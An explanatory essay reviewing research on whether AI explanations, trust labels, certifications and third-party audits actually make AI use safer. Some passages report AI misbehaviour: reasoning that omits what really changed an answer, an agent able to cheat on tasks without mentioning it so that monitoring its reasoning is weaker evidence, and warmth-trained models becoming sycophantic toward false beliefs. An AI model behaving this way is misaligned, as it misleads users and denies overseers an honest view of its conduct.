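A chatbot that gives reasons for its answers usually feels safer to use than one that doesn't. By the likelihood-ratio test, though, those reasons are evidence that an answer is right only if right answers tend to come with better reasons than wrong ones. Chatbots can write fluent reasons for either. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer to a question, and then the wrong one. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the justifications for right answers 5.52 on average, and those for wrong answers 5.51.

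### How an explanation can persuade without informing

People often take any explanation as a sign of competence. This is reasonably reliable with doctors, since one who can explain a diagnosis probably knows more than one who can't, but it is unreliable with a language model, which can easily produce an explanation of anything. Developers also train many models on people's preferences between answers. People tend to prefer long, detailed answers, so this training rewards explanations that look good, whether or not they help anyone find a mistake.

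Checking an explanation takes effort. Someone who asks whether two medicines interact may get four paragraphs about liver enzymes that would take an hour and a pharmacology textbook to verify. Most people will instead judge the answer by how fluent and expert it sounds.

An AI system's explanation can give correct reasons why an answer is true without describing how the system reached it. Similarly, a student who copies an answer from a neighbour may work out a good justification afterwards, but the teacher can't use it to predict how the student will do in the next exam.

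### Explanations with nothing in them

People are more likely to go along with a request that comes with a reason, even an empty one like "because I need to". In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested whether people respond the same way to explanations from a computer. Thirty people used a prototype that gave nutrition advice, with a real explanation for one group, an empty one for another and none for the third. People seemed to trust the prototype about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, but with so few people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

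In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) ran a larger test that measured performance as well as feelings. They asked 189 people to choose the best age for imaginary Americans to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. In ten practice rounds, everyone saw the right answer after choosing. One group got nothing more, a second also got an explanation that added no information, and a third got an explanation that reflected how to work out the best age. Everyone then did ten more rounds without help, for money.

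People found the empty and the useful explanations equally satisfying, but those who read the useful ones made smaller errors in the final rounds than those who read the empty ones. People who read the empty explanations did no better than people who got none. The advantage of useful explanations over none was less certain, because it was statistically significant for the money people earned but not for the size of their errors.

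Explanations don't always reassure people. Shymanski and colleagues cite an experiment in which empty explanations increased trust only when people thought a human had written them. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), people who got full explanations of a software agent's behaviour trusted it less than people who got none, perhaps because the explanations were too long or complicated. The agent was trustworthy, so the extra information made their judgement worse. Explanations of why it had chosen one action over another led to more trust than full explanations did.

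### Explanations that hide the real reason

An explanation can match a system's decisions and still conceal how it makes them. Suppose a program rejects every job applicant over 50 and accepts the rest. If all the applicants over 50, and none of the younger ones, have an old type of certificate, then the explanation "it rejects people with the old certificate" fits every decision, even though the program never looks at certificates.

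Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, used overlaps like this to mislead law students about a program for bail decisions. The program predicted which defendants would flee or reoffend, partly from their race and gender. In an earlier survey, the students had said that it should use neither, but should consider whether defendants had previously been jailed or missed court dates. Each of 41 students then saw either the program's actual rules or one of three simplified explanations, all of which matched its decisions at least 97% of the time. The students said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

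| What the students saw | Share who would trust it |
| --- | --- |
| The program's actual rules | 9% |
| An explanation with race, gender, jail and missed court dates | 10% |
| An explanation with none of these | 70% |
| An explanation with only jail and missed court dates | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, but the gap is too large to be a fluke. Six other students could ask for different explanations of the program, and only one trusted it. Six people can't establish much, but a bias is presumably harder to hide from someone who chooses the questions.

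Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people on purpose, but a language model's stated reasoning can leave out the real reason without anyone intending it. Researchers can look for this by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but switches to C when researchers add a note that a professor favours C. If its stated reasoning then gives only chemical grounds for C and doesn't mention the professor, it has left out what changed the answer.

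Kim and colleagues cite several studies that found models' explanations often unfaithful in this sense. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) makes a similar point about reasoning models, which write intermediate text before they answer. The answer can be right even if this text doesn't reflect the model's computation or make sense to a reader. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also appear to show users a summary rather than the full text, so the real reason can also be lost in the summary.

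Many users assume that an AI's explanation describes how it reached its answer. When Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, nine thought at least some of its answers showed roughly how it had reached them, for instance because the answer went step by step. Three participants, all of whom knew a lot about language models, firmly disagreed. One of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation".

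This matters most when someone reads the reasoning to check the system and not just the answer. A developer might read an AI agent's reasoning to find out whether it is cheating on its tasks. If the agent can cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning, finding no mention of cheating is weaker evidence of good behavior than it seems.

### Agreeing with right and wrong advice alike

Early research on AI explanations seemed encouraging, because people who were given explanations often made better decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that in the studies they reviewed, the AI was much better at the task than the people. For example, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with an AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would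 have raised their scores, even if it didn't help them catch any of its mistakes.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its suggestion and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review or a short argument for the suggested answer.

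On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. On the beer reviews, people scored 89% when they saw the AI's suggestion and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations raised accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right and lowered it when the suggestion was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out in the average. Both effects also appeared on the LSAT questions.

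Book reviews were an exception, since explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes early and learned to ignore it.

Kim and colleagues found the same effect with language models. They gave 308 people eight hard yes-or-no questions each, along with answers that were wrong half the time. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

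| What came with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| An explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Both | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without an explanation or sources, people agreed more often when the answers were wrong, because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, while adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it for wrong ones.

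Whether this makes people more accurate overall depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people kept agreeing at the rates in the table:

| What came with the answer | People's accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | If it is right 90% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45% | 63% |
| An explanation | 48% | 72% |
| Sources | 53% | 69% |

With the more accurate AI, explanations are the better choice on average, though they still make people worse at catching its errors. That tradeoff is good for a trivia quiz but may be bad for medicine doses, where the harm from one wrong answer can outweigh the benefit of a hundred right ones.

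More persuasive explanations don't seem to help people make better decisions. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), narrative explanations made people rely somewhat more on an AI's predictions but didn't substantially change the accuracy of their decisions, regardless of how persuasive the narrative was.

### Longer answers and stated uncertainty

Length alone can make an answer more convincing. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, had 301 people estimate the probability that answers from three now-old models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, were right. People were more confident in answers with long explanations, typically around 100 words, than in answers with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation beyond "I am sure" or "I am not sure".

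The longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, people who had seen the models' usual explanations were more confident in the right one about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities that the models had internally assigned to their answers were higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time, so the explanations were leaving out information that could have helped people recognise errors.

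Steyvers and colleagues then looked at what would happen if the wording matched those internal probabilities, so that a model wrote "I am not sure" when its probability was low. They kept only the judgements people had made when the wording happened to match. People's confidence became better calibrated, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers did not become more accurate. Most of them knew little about the subjects, so they had no better answer to give when they doubted the model's. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions.

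Showing people the AI's probabilities had a similarly mixed effect in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), another experiment with LSAT questions. When people saw the probabilities as well as the AI's answer, they corrected 35% of its errors, up from 27.5%, but agreed with only 55% of its right answers, down from 62.5%. Overall accuracy fell slightly, from 48.5% to 47%. Bansal and colleagues' participants did well when shown a confidence score, but no group saw the AI's suggestion without the score, so it is unclear how much the score contributed.

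Stated uncertainty should be more useful to people who can also ask someone else. Suppose a medical chatbot marks 20% of its answers as uncertain, and half of those are right, compared with 95% of the rest. Someone who follows every answer will be right 86% of the time. If they instead ask a pharmacist, who is right 99% of the time, whenever an answer is marked uncertain, they will be right about 96% of the time. The warnings make them less confident in a fifth of the chatbot's answers but improve their decisions, only because they can ask the pharmacist.

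### A warm tone

Developers can also reassure people by giving an AI a friendly, sympathetic manner. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether this affects the content of its answers. They had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on questions with known answers.

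The warm models made more errors on all four tests. The increase was 8.6 percentage points for medical questions, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 for trivia. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average was 7.4. The Oxford Internet Institute (2026), in an article with the same title, gives the example of the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm one might begin, "Coughing is an interesting response when someone is experiencing a heart attack".

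The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad. It was 11 points when users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Models tend to take the user's side even without extra training in warmth. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, describes a study in which 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

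To find out whether any retraining would have caused the errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. These models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth caused the errors.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three models on a larger set of similar conversations without changing the tone, and the models' scores often fell at least as much as those of models trained on warm versions. One model's trivia score dropped from 0.49 to 0.35 with the tone unchanged, but only to 0.44 with warm replies. They mainly blame the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

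The disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. Rewriting replies in a direct style could improve a model's accuracy, which would hide damage from the training itself. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that their warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, which could have done more damage.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that being warm about everything does some harm. They trained models on a smaller set of questions that were closer to the tests. The replies were either warm on every topic or varied in tone to suit the topic. The varied replies were direct for maths, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support and firm where a model might otherwise agree with a false belief. One test measured honesty, meaning whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to.

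| Model | Honesty before training | After training: always warm | After training: tone suits the topic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

All three models were less honest when they were always warm. Some of the difference could come from firm replies making the models more honest, rather than warm replies making them less honest. Either way, a developer who wants a comforting chatbot can ask for comfort where it is useful and bluntness elsewhere.

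Neither group measured whether users felt more secure. Ibrahim and colleagues did check that people found the retrained models warmer, and they define warmth partly as signalling trustworthiness, so the models probably also made users feel more secure. If so, sad users would be most at risk, because the warm models' extra errors were most common in replies to people who said they were sad.

### When an explanation improves decisions

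A sensible user checks an AI's answer when the check costs less than it can be expected to save:

cost of checking < chance of an error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error

Suppose a chatbot plans a train journey, and 10% of its plans contain a mistake that would delay the traveller by an hour. A check that catches every mistake is worth up to 6 minutes of the traveller's time. Checking by planning the journey from scratch would take 15 minutes, so the traveller is better off trusting the chatbot. If the answer lists each train with a link to its timetable, checking takes 2 minutes and is worthwhile. Three paragraphs praising the route would take time to read and might not reveal the mistake.

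On this account, overreliance is partly a reasonable response to explanations that are hard to check. It also gets more tempting as AI improves. If only one plan in 1,000 had a mistake, checking each plan would be worth less than 4 seconds of a person's time. Checking is still worthwhile when an error would be very serious, for example before the chatbot transfers someone's savings.

Explanations are well suited to LSAT questions because each question contains everything needed to check an answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations from a language model raised people's accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. People agreed with more of the AI's right answers (89% instead of 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (47.5% instead of 27.5%). These figures imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so people without explanations would have scored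 higher by copying all its answers, but people with explanations scored higher than the AI.

This is the clearest evidence that explanations can inform people as well as persuade them, but it conflicts with Bansal and colleagues' result for the same kind of question. The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' study were written by a human expert and were at most two sentences long. In the 2026 experiment, expert explanations raised accuracy only to 55.5%, less than the language model's did. More detailed reasoning may have given people more to check, although Steyvers and colleagues found that extra length didn't help people who knew little about the subject.

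An explanation is also more useful if it helps readers notice errors in the answer. One of the wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. The explanation gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with 70% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves like this, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had contradictions, so those questions may have been easier. It would still be a mistake for developers to remove such contradictions without fixing the answers.

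Sources let people check an answer against something the model didn't write, but most of the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment (189 of 308) never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who had links but ignored them. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, but fake ones could make a wrong answer look better supported.

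Another approach is to have the AI argue against its own answer. Palod and colleagues gave five groups of 25 high-school graduates maths and science problems that were too hard for them, along with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. The last column below follows from the published accuracy figures.

| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
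| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided version helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that the model's reasoning and one-sided arguments were persuasive but not informative. Their figures are more favourable to the full reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong ones by only 2. People who saw it judged 60% of the answers correctly, the same as those who saw arguments on both sides, although the two-sided version produced the lowest acceptance of wrong answers. But each percentage comes from only about 100 judgements, so the 6-point improvement over showing the answer alone could easily be chance. Bansal and colleagues, with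 larger groups, found no significant benefit from explaining the AI's second choice as well as its first.

Finally, the reader needs to be able to check the answer, and to fix or reject it if it's wrong. An AI that writes a spreadsheet formula can show its results for a few rows whose totals the user already knows. The user can compare them in a minute, and can fix the formula or do without it if they don't match. An AI's account of why it would behave safely in an untested situation offers no such check. It could be accurate, but readers would probably find it just as convincing if it weren't.

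## Certificates, labels and audits

Most people can't test an AI system themselves, so they may rely on a certificate from someone who has. How much the certificate should reassure them depends on what the certifier examined. For a medical chatbot, it could be any of these:

| What the certifier examines | What the certifier might do | What could still be wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The product's measured behaviour | Ask 2,000 questions about doses and count the errors | The chatbot may do worse on other questions |
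| The process of making it | Check that the developer tests each version before release | The tests may be too easy |
| The organisation's management system | Check that someone is responsible for AI risks and reviews them every year | The company may review a risk carefully and decide to live with it |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for management systems. An organisation that follows it writes an AI policy, assesses the risks of its systems and their effects on people, audits itself and corrects what it finds. Outside certifiers then check that it does these things. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so two companies could hold the same certificate even if one company's chatbot gave ten times as many wrong drug doses. The certificate is still some evidence of safety, because a company that looks for faults will probably find more of them.

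The European Union's AI Act requires developers to carry out a conformity assessment of each "high-risk" system, such as a program that rates people's creditworthiness, before selling it. This involves checking the system against the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight, then signing a declaration that it complies. For most stand-alone systems, the developer does this without an outside check. Outside assessors are involved mainly for some biometric systems, and for AI in products that already need outside assessment, such as many medical devices. The system gets a CE mark either way, and only an identification number beside the mark shows that an outsider took part.

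These duties are not yet in force. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI embedded in other products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains that the dates moved partly because the technical standards companies need for the assessment weren't ready. In late 2026, a European bank's customers therefore can't assume that anyone, even the developer, has assessed its credit-scoring program under the Act.

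People disagree about whether developers should be able to certify themselves. In the interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), one person wanted a central authority so that companies couldn't make up their own labels, while another cared only that the result was correct. Japan's JC-STAR label, which the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency launched in 2025, lets manufacturers declare for themselves that a product meets the two lower levels but requires outside evaluation for the two higher ones. The label covers the security of internet-connected devices, such as how they handle passwords, so a smart speaker could earn it and still give dangerous medical advice.

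A certificate can also go out of date. WIK's *Trust in data processing*, a German review of 49 seals and certificates, says they confirm that a company met the criteria on a specific date. This is a bigger limitation for an AI model than for a physical product such as a ladder, because the developer may replace the model several times before the certificate expires.

### What labels do to trust

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested an existing Swiss label for digital services. Auditors award the label after checking 35 criteria for security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. It lasts three years, with two further audits in that time. The researchers asked 302 Swiss adults to imagine one AI system for a low-stakes task, such as recommending music, and another for a high-stakes task, such as medical diagnosis. Participants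 rated both systems from 0 to 100, read about the label, then rated them again as if both had earned it.

| | Before the label | With the label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |

The label raised trust most where mistakes would be most serious. Some of the increase may be due to the study's design, because everyone gave a second rating just after reading about the label and could guess what the researchers were looking for. A comparison group that rated the systems twice without seeing a label would have helped test this.

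The label also covered less about safety than people might have supposed. It left out how often an AI system is right. Scharowski and colleagues separately interviewed 12 people, some of whom warned that this omission could encourage blind trust. Eleven of the 12 understood "security" roughly as the label's criteria define it, but only two understood "fair user interaction" roughly as the criteria do. *Using Certifications to Signal Trustworthiness* (2023), a study of an Austrian charity label with 192 participants, similarly found that people's expectations of the label were "high and partly exaggerated".

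Later experiments on AI labels have produced differing results on how much labels raise trust. *In seal we trust* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the issuing institution. This response is sensible if the institution deserves the trust.

Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tested traffic-light labels with 100 people from Germany and Austria. Participants looked at imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, each with a green, yellow or red label or none. Pfeuffer assigned the labels at random but told participants that the labels reflected the European Commission's criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust, acceptance and intention to use the product all rose from red to yellow to green, and people said they would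 pay more for a product with a better label. An earlier study, *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, found the same pattern in trust with labels for data security and privacy.

People who scored higher on AI literacy tended to trust products with green labels more, and those with red labels less, than other people did. Relying on the labels was reasonable because they had no better information, but it means that expertise may not protect buyers from a false label.

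Pfeuffer's participants rated unlabelled products about the same as yellow ones, which would be a problem for a voluntary scheme. If a company expects its voice assistant to get a red label, it can stay out of the scheme and buyers will treat the assistant as average. Companies will therefore enter their green products but not their red ones, and shoppers will rarely see the red labels that would have warned them. Buyers could prevent this by assuming the worst about unlabelled products, but the participants didn't do so. Making the label compulsory would also prevent it.

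None of these experiments measured whether labels reduced harm, and Pfeuffer's couldn't have, because its products didn't exist. Certification may also make people less careful. A summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, describes an experiment in which people trusted certified systems more before using them (an average of 3.53, against 3.19 for uncertified systems) but were less vigilant with them (3.67 against 3.87). A vendor's summary is weak evidence, and less vigilance would be harmless if the certified systems made fewer errors.

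### Why weak applicants want a seal

A seal most helps the companies that customers trust least. Suppose people believe that 90% of websites with a certain seal are honest. The seal barely helps a famous shop that they already think is 89% likely to be honest, but it raises their estimate for an obscure shop from 50% to 90%. If both shops pay the same fee and the certifier checks very little, the obscure shop has much more reason to apply.

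Many obscure shops are honest, and a seal can help them find customers. The Austrian charity label, for instance, mainly benefited charities that weren't widely known. But dishonest shops have the same incentive to get a seal. If they apply more often than honest ones, which economists call adverse selection, a shop with the seal is more likely to be dishonest than one without it.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, found evidence of adverse selection among privacy seals for websites. The data covered about half a million popular sites and came from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested sites with software. The software entered a different email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that arrived. It also installed the programs that sites offered to check them for spyware. Edelman compared the results for sites with and without the TRUSTe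 and BBBOnLine seals.

| | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without it | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The seal's likelihood ratio for safety was about 0.45, so seeing it should have made a visitor slightly less confident in the site.

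One possible explanation is that certified sites tend to be complicated, which gives them more ways to fail the tests. Edelman checked this by comparing only sites that had sign-up forms or downloads, and those with the TRUSTe seal still did worse. Another possible explanation is that the seal and the tests covered different things. TRUSTe's rules concerned privacy policies and didn't limit how much email a site could send. Maxmoolah.com, which offered free gifts, could therefore keep its seal even though signing up led to 485 emails a week. Edelman argued that visitors were misled either way, because they took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. Edelman also sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, so the choice of data calls for some caution.

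TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of Edelman's findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every site that earned it had to change something first. This could be true without contradicting Edelman. If 8% of applicants were untrustworthy at first, and the changes reduced that to 5.4%, TRUSTe would have made the web safer even though sites with its seal were still more likely than other sites to be untrustworthy.

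TRUSTe had little financial reason to be strict. Sites paid it up to $7,999 a year, and it earned nothing from those it refused. By Edelman's account, it had revoked only two certificates in ten years. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a site to change anything.

TRUSTe's members also seem to have got worse over time. None of the 28 sites it certified in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 it certified in January 2006. Edelman judged the earlier members by how they behaved later, so the trend is approximate, but it fits the idea that respectable early members gave the seal a good reputation and worse sites then paid to use it.

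BBBOnLine was stricter. Applicants had to join a local Better Business Bureau, a business association that handles customers' complaints, and have a satisfactory record with it. Three of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, compared with about seven expected from the rate among other sites, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. But its checks were slow, it had issued only 631 certificates, and it eventually stopped accepting new applicants. When applicants choose and pay their certifier, the market may favour a lax one even if customers would be better off with a strict one.

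### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers that use software to choose among job applicants. Since July 2023, they have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the software for racial and sex bias. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the software.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

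If a program selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. By a common rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply even if the ratio it publishes is far below 0.8.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants, spending up to half an hour on each site. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because it covers only software that replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer without a report might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might be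 hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

Employers have a reason to hide bad results. The fine for doing so is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a more expensive lawsuit. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. Auditors also said that many hiring programs, perhaps most, break the 0.8 rule, yet only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8.

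Selective publication can make a market look much fairer than it is. Suppose 100 employers commission audits of their programs and half get a bad result. If 90% of those with good results publish them and 10% of those with bad results do, the public sees 45 good reports and 5 bad ones. A reader would conclude that 90% of the programs pass, when only 50% do.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected all 116 audits they could find. Their result was less flattering, as 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The two studies disagree less than it seems, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to put it in the 53%. Even so, Gerchick and colleagues thought the audits were failing to detect signs of bias.

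The main problem was missing data. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Suppose the program in the earlier example also judged 100 people whose sex nobody recorded. If all 100 were women and the program rejected them, it would have selected 40 of 200 women, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.4. If it selected them instead, women would become the most-selected group, and the men's ratio would fall to about 0.71. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the published ratios and found that 70% could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Under the milder assumption that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, 28% could have been below 0.8.

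Some audits didn't use data from real applicants. The law allows test data when there are too few real records, and 16% of the audit reports used it. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are about equal across groups, whatever the hiring program does, so the audit couldn't have detected bias. Employers can also pool their records with other users of the same program, so an employer's published audit may contain few or none of its own decisions.

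The companies selling the software still used such audits to reassure customers. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The published version of the audit didn't show how many applicants from each group the software had screened.

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city relied on complaints to discover violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached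 the right department.

In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement now that the city has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so would benefit. Better enforcement could produce more audits, but it wouldn't fill in missing data or require an employer to stop using a biased program. Nobody knows whether the law has reduced discrimination, since the published audits are too few and too selective to show it.

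### Changing who pays the auditor

A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors become much more honest when the companies they audit no longer choose and pay them. Factories there with high pollution potential must hire an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Before the trial, the regulator, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. An audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, so some auditors were probably making up the numbers.

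Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories for two years. Half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
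3. They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that emissions were within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they were less likely to attract attention than a perfect result. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

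This makes a pass more reliable. Suppose that another 30 readings in every 100 really are within the limit. Under the old system, 59 readings pass, and nearly half of those passes are false. Under the new one, 36 pass and only 6 of those passes are false.

Some auditors worked for both groups of factories during the trial, and they reported more truthfully about the factories under the new system, where a factory couldn't dismiss them for an unwelcome result and someone might check their work. The improvement therefore didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

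Average emissions from factories under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations. If emissions followed a bell curve, that would move a typical factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator punishes readings far above the limit most severely. Truthful audits gave factories a reason to clean up only because bad results had consequences, and New York's law doesn't guarantee any.

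The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new system got all four. Other evidence from the second year suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped. If the repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, a regulator that copied only the central fund might see less improvement than it expected. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries.

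A regulator could still try the same approach for AI. New York could collect a fee from every employer that uses hiring software, assign the auditors itself and have a second team repeat one audit in five. It could also require employers to send every result to a public register, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, so they couldn't hide the bad ones. This would cost more than the current system, and the city would first have to decide which employers the law covers.

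An AI audit is harder to repeat than a chimney inspection. The engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. A second team checking a chatbot would need the same version of the model, and one checking a hiring program would need the applicants' records. The first and second teams could also use the same bad test and agree on a misleading result. Repeat measurements are still a promising way to keep auditors honest about common errors, such as wrong doses, because a second team can count them again. If a catastrophe has never happened, the second team has nothing to count and would have to judge the developer's argument that it won't happen.

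## Safety cases, risk reports and test scores

When a developer says its AI won't cause a catastrophe, outsiders can ask why it thinks so. Engineers in several industries answer that question with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain, for example, requires one for offshore oil rigs. Unlike a third-party certificate, which gives readers someone else's verdict, a safety case gives them the reasons, so they can look for mistakes.

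### How a safety case is built

A safety case has four parts: a claim about how safe the system is, evidence such as test results, an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim, and the assumptions that the argument needs. Suppose a hospital wants to use a program that suggests doses, with a pharmacist approving every prescription. Its safety case might look like this:

| Part | In the hospital's safety case | What the reader must take on trust |
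| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim | At most 1 prescription in 100,000 reaches a patient with a wrong dose | Nothing, because readers can judge for themselves whether that is low enough |
| Argument | The program gets at most 1 dose in 500 wrong, and pharmacists miss at most 1 wrong dose in 200 | Nothing, because readers can do the multiplication |
| Evidence | The program made 25 errors on 20,000 old prescriptions, and pharmacists missed 4 of 2,000 errors planted in a trial | That the hospital ran the tests as described and didn't leave out worse results |
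| Assumptions | Pharmacists will be as careful on the ward as in the trial, and as good at spotting the program's errors as the planted ones | That the hospital has good reasons for believing this |

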